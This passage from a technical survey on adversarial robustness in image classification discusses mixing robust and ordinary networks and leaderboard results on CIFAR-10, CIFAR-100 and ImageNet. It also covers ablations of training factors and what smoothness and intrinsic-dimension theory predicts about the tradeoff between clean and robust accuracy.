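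$$q(x) = (1-m)\,q_{\text{ordinary}}(x) + m\,q_{\text{robust}}(x).$$

The method works because a robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability at least $g$ higher than any other label. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an attack can make the ordinary network give a wrong label a probability at most 1 higher than the correct label. The mixture is therefore still right if $mg > 1-m$, where $m$ is the robust network's weight.

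With $m = 0.6$, the mixture is guaranteed to choose the correct label if the robust network gives that label a lead of more than 0.67 over every other label. If the robust network gives 0.85 to the correct label and 0.10 to a wrong one under attack, the mixture gives the correct label at least 0.51 and the wrong one at most 0.46, even if the ordinary network gives the wrong label probability 1. On a clean image, the robust network might give 0.35 to the correct label and 0.45 to another. If the ordinary network gives the correct label probability 1, the mixture gives the two labels 0.61 and 0.27, which corrects the mistake. Mixing raw scores would give no such guarantee, because an attack can raise a raw score without a fixed limit.

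The full method also trains a small network that adjusts $m$ for each image, placing more weight on the robust classifier when the input looks attacked. On CIFAR-100 this gave 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy. A later method, MixedNUTS (2024), reshapes the robust network's outputs before mixing and needs no further training. RobustBench lists the following CIFAR-100 scores.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
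|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million generated images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |

MixedNUTS gains eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. This comes close to demonstrating that the lower clean accuracy of robust classifiers results from a shortfall in training, but robust accuracy still falls slightly, and the combination includes a second large network.

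Tests of a mixture have to attack the whole system, because an attack on the robust network alone may leave the ordinary network's prediction intact and make the mixture look safer than it is. An adversary can also try to make the network that sets $m$ treat an attacked image as clean. Even an attack on the whole system can fail when the system is vulnerable, because an ordinary network's probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that the gradients almost vanish. The leaderboard's figures for MixedNUTS therefore come from an adaptive version of AutoAttack, which lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 70.08% to 69.71%.

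### Changing one factor at a time

Most leaderboard entries differ in several ways at once, but the few comparisons below change only one factor, or nearly so. The CIFAR-10 row comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), as listed on RobustBench. The other rows come from Wang and colleagues' experiments on a transformer with about 87 million parameters. They trained it adversarially in two stages, a long, computationally light one followed by a short, intensive one. They measured robust accuracy using 20 steps of gradient descent, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

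| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding extra images, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% → 91.1% | 57.1% → 65.9% |
| Full-size instead of half-size images in the first stage, ImageNet | 73.0% → 75.5% | 52.5% → 54.5% |
| Three attack steps instead of one in the second stage, ImageNet | 75.0% → 73.0% | 50.6% → 52.5% |

More data and more computation raised both accuracies, while a stronger training attack raised one and lowered the other by about the same amount.

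Changing the architecture can also raise both clean and robust accuracy. *EasyRobust* found that a small transformer beat a convolutional network of similar size by 1.3 points on clean ImageNet images and 4.3 points under attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) improved robustness by changing only minor details of the architecture, chiefly the first layers that divide an image into patches. *S2O* (2026), a training method that uses statistics of the network's weights during adversarial training, raised both accuracies for two transformers.

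Switching from ordinary to adversarial training still clearly lowers clean accuracy. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained the same three transformers both ways on ImageNet. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.4% to 82.7%, and adversarial training gave accuracies about 10 points lower. However, *RobustART* (2021) reports that a form of adversarial training with a radius of only 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers and lowered that of convolutional networks. A little adversarial training also improved clean predictions in linear regression when data were scarce.

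Testing on a single dataset can miss some of the accuracy lost through adversarial training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) examined versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after brief adversarial training on ImageNet. They still did well on ImageNet, but their accuracy fell by about 45 to 50 points on a set of unusually difficult photographs and by about 30 points on another set of everyday objects. A model trained adversarially on varied data from the start avoided much of this loss.

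### What the smoothness rates predict for images

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images, each with $d = 3{,}072$ values. For a Lipschitz function, the classical clean rate from the section on smooth regression is then

$$n^{-2/(2+d)} = 50{,}000^{-2/3074} \approx 0.993 .$$

With constants of 1, this error is barely lower than it would be with no data, and halving it would take about $10^{463}$ times as many images. Yet ordinary networks label more than 95% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the true function must be far easier to learn than the hardest Lipschitz function of 3,072 variables.

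We also cannot tell from the theory whether attacks matter at this dimension. Peng and Yang's attack term for a Lipschitz function is $r^2$. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031, it equals 0.001, far below the clean term. But the same attack can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74, which makes the attack term 3.0, well above the clean term. Changing the norm changes the attack term only by a constant factor when $d$ is fixed, but that factor is about 3,000 here.

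Very high smoothness would improve the clean rate, but $\beta$ would have to be 1,536, half the number of input values, to reach $n^{-1/2}$. Low intrinsic dimension is a more plausible explanation. If images lie near a smooth surface of dimension $k$, then $k$ replaces $d$ in the clean rate. The table uses values of $k$ estimated for datasets other than CIFAR-10. These are $k = 14$, the estimate for handwritten digits that Javanmard and Mehrabi cite, and $k = 40$, the low estimate for ImageNet that Bubeck and Sellke cite.

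| Dimension | Clean rate, 50,000 images | Clean rate, 300 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 14 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The last column treats generated images as independent new samples, which they are not, so it shows the most that they could contribute.

Low intrinsic dimension explains less about robustness. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every pixel separately, which usually moves an image off the surface where the data lie. The clean rate does not apply to predictions there. A local average would still work if its window were wider than the attack, because the window would contain nearby training images. A neural network has no such window, and ordinary training does little to control its output away from the data.

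### Explanations that the scores can separate

The best CIFAR-10 network of 2024 is 6.5 points more accurate than the best of 2017 on clean images, and almost 30 points more accurate under attacks of the same radius. So most of the loss of clean accuracy in 2017 could have been avoided with better training, larger networks and more images.

These measurements cannot show whether the remaining gap would close with unlimited data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that larger samples reduced both clean and robust error on three image datasets, but this would happen whether or not clean and robust accuracy conflict in the population. Adding generated images doesn't answer the question either, because they all derive from the same 50,000 photographs. A fair test would also have to give the ordinary network the same additional data.

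Chowdhury and Urner's bound implies that a population conflict can reduce clean accuracy by at most the share of inputs within the attack radius of the Bayes classifier's boundary. If people's labels are used in place of the Bayes classifier's, the invalid images imply that this share is at least 7% on CIFAR-10. The bound therefore allows a conflict as large as the whole 5.8-point gap to the best ordinary model, but the scores don't show that one exists.

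The effect of a stronger training attack also has two possible explanations. Networks might lose clean accuracy because they stop using faint patterns that an adversary can erase, as in the weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, or because they have too little data or capacity to fit a more complicated robust rule. Either could produce the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Repeating that experiment with much more data and larger networks would help to distinguish them, since the tradeoff should shrink towards zero only if the faint patterns are not needed.
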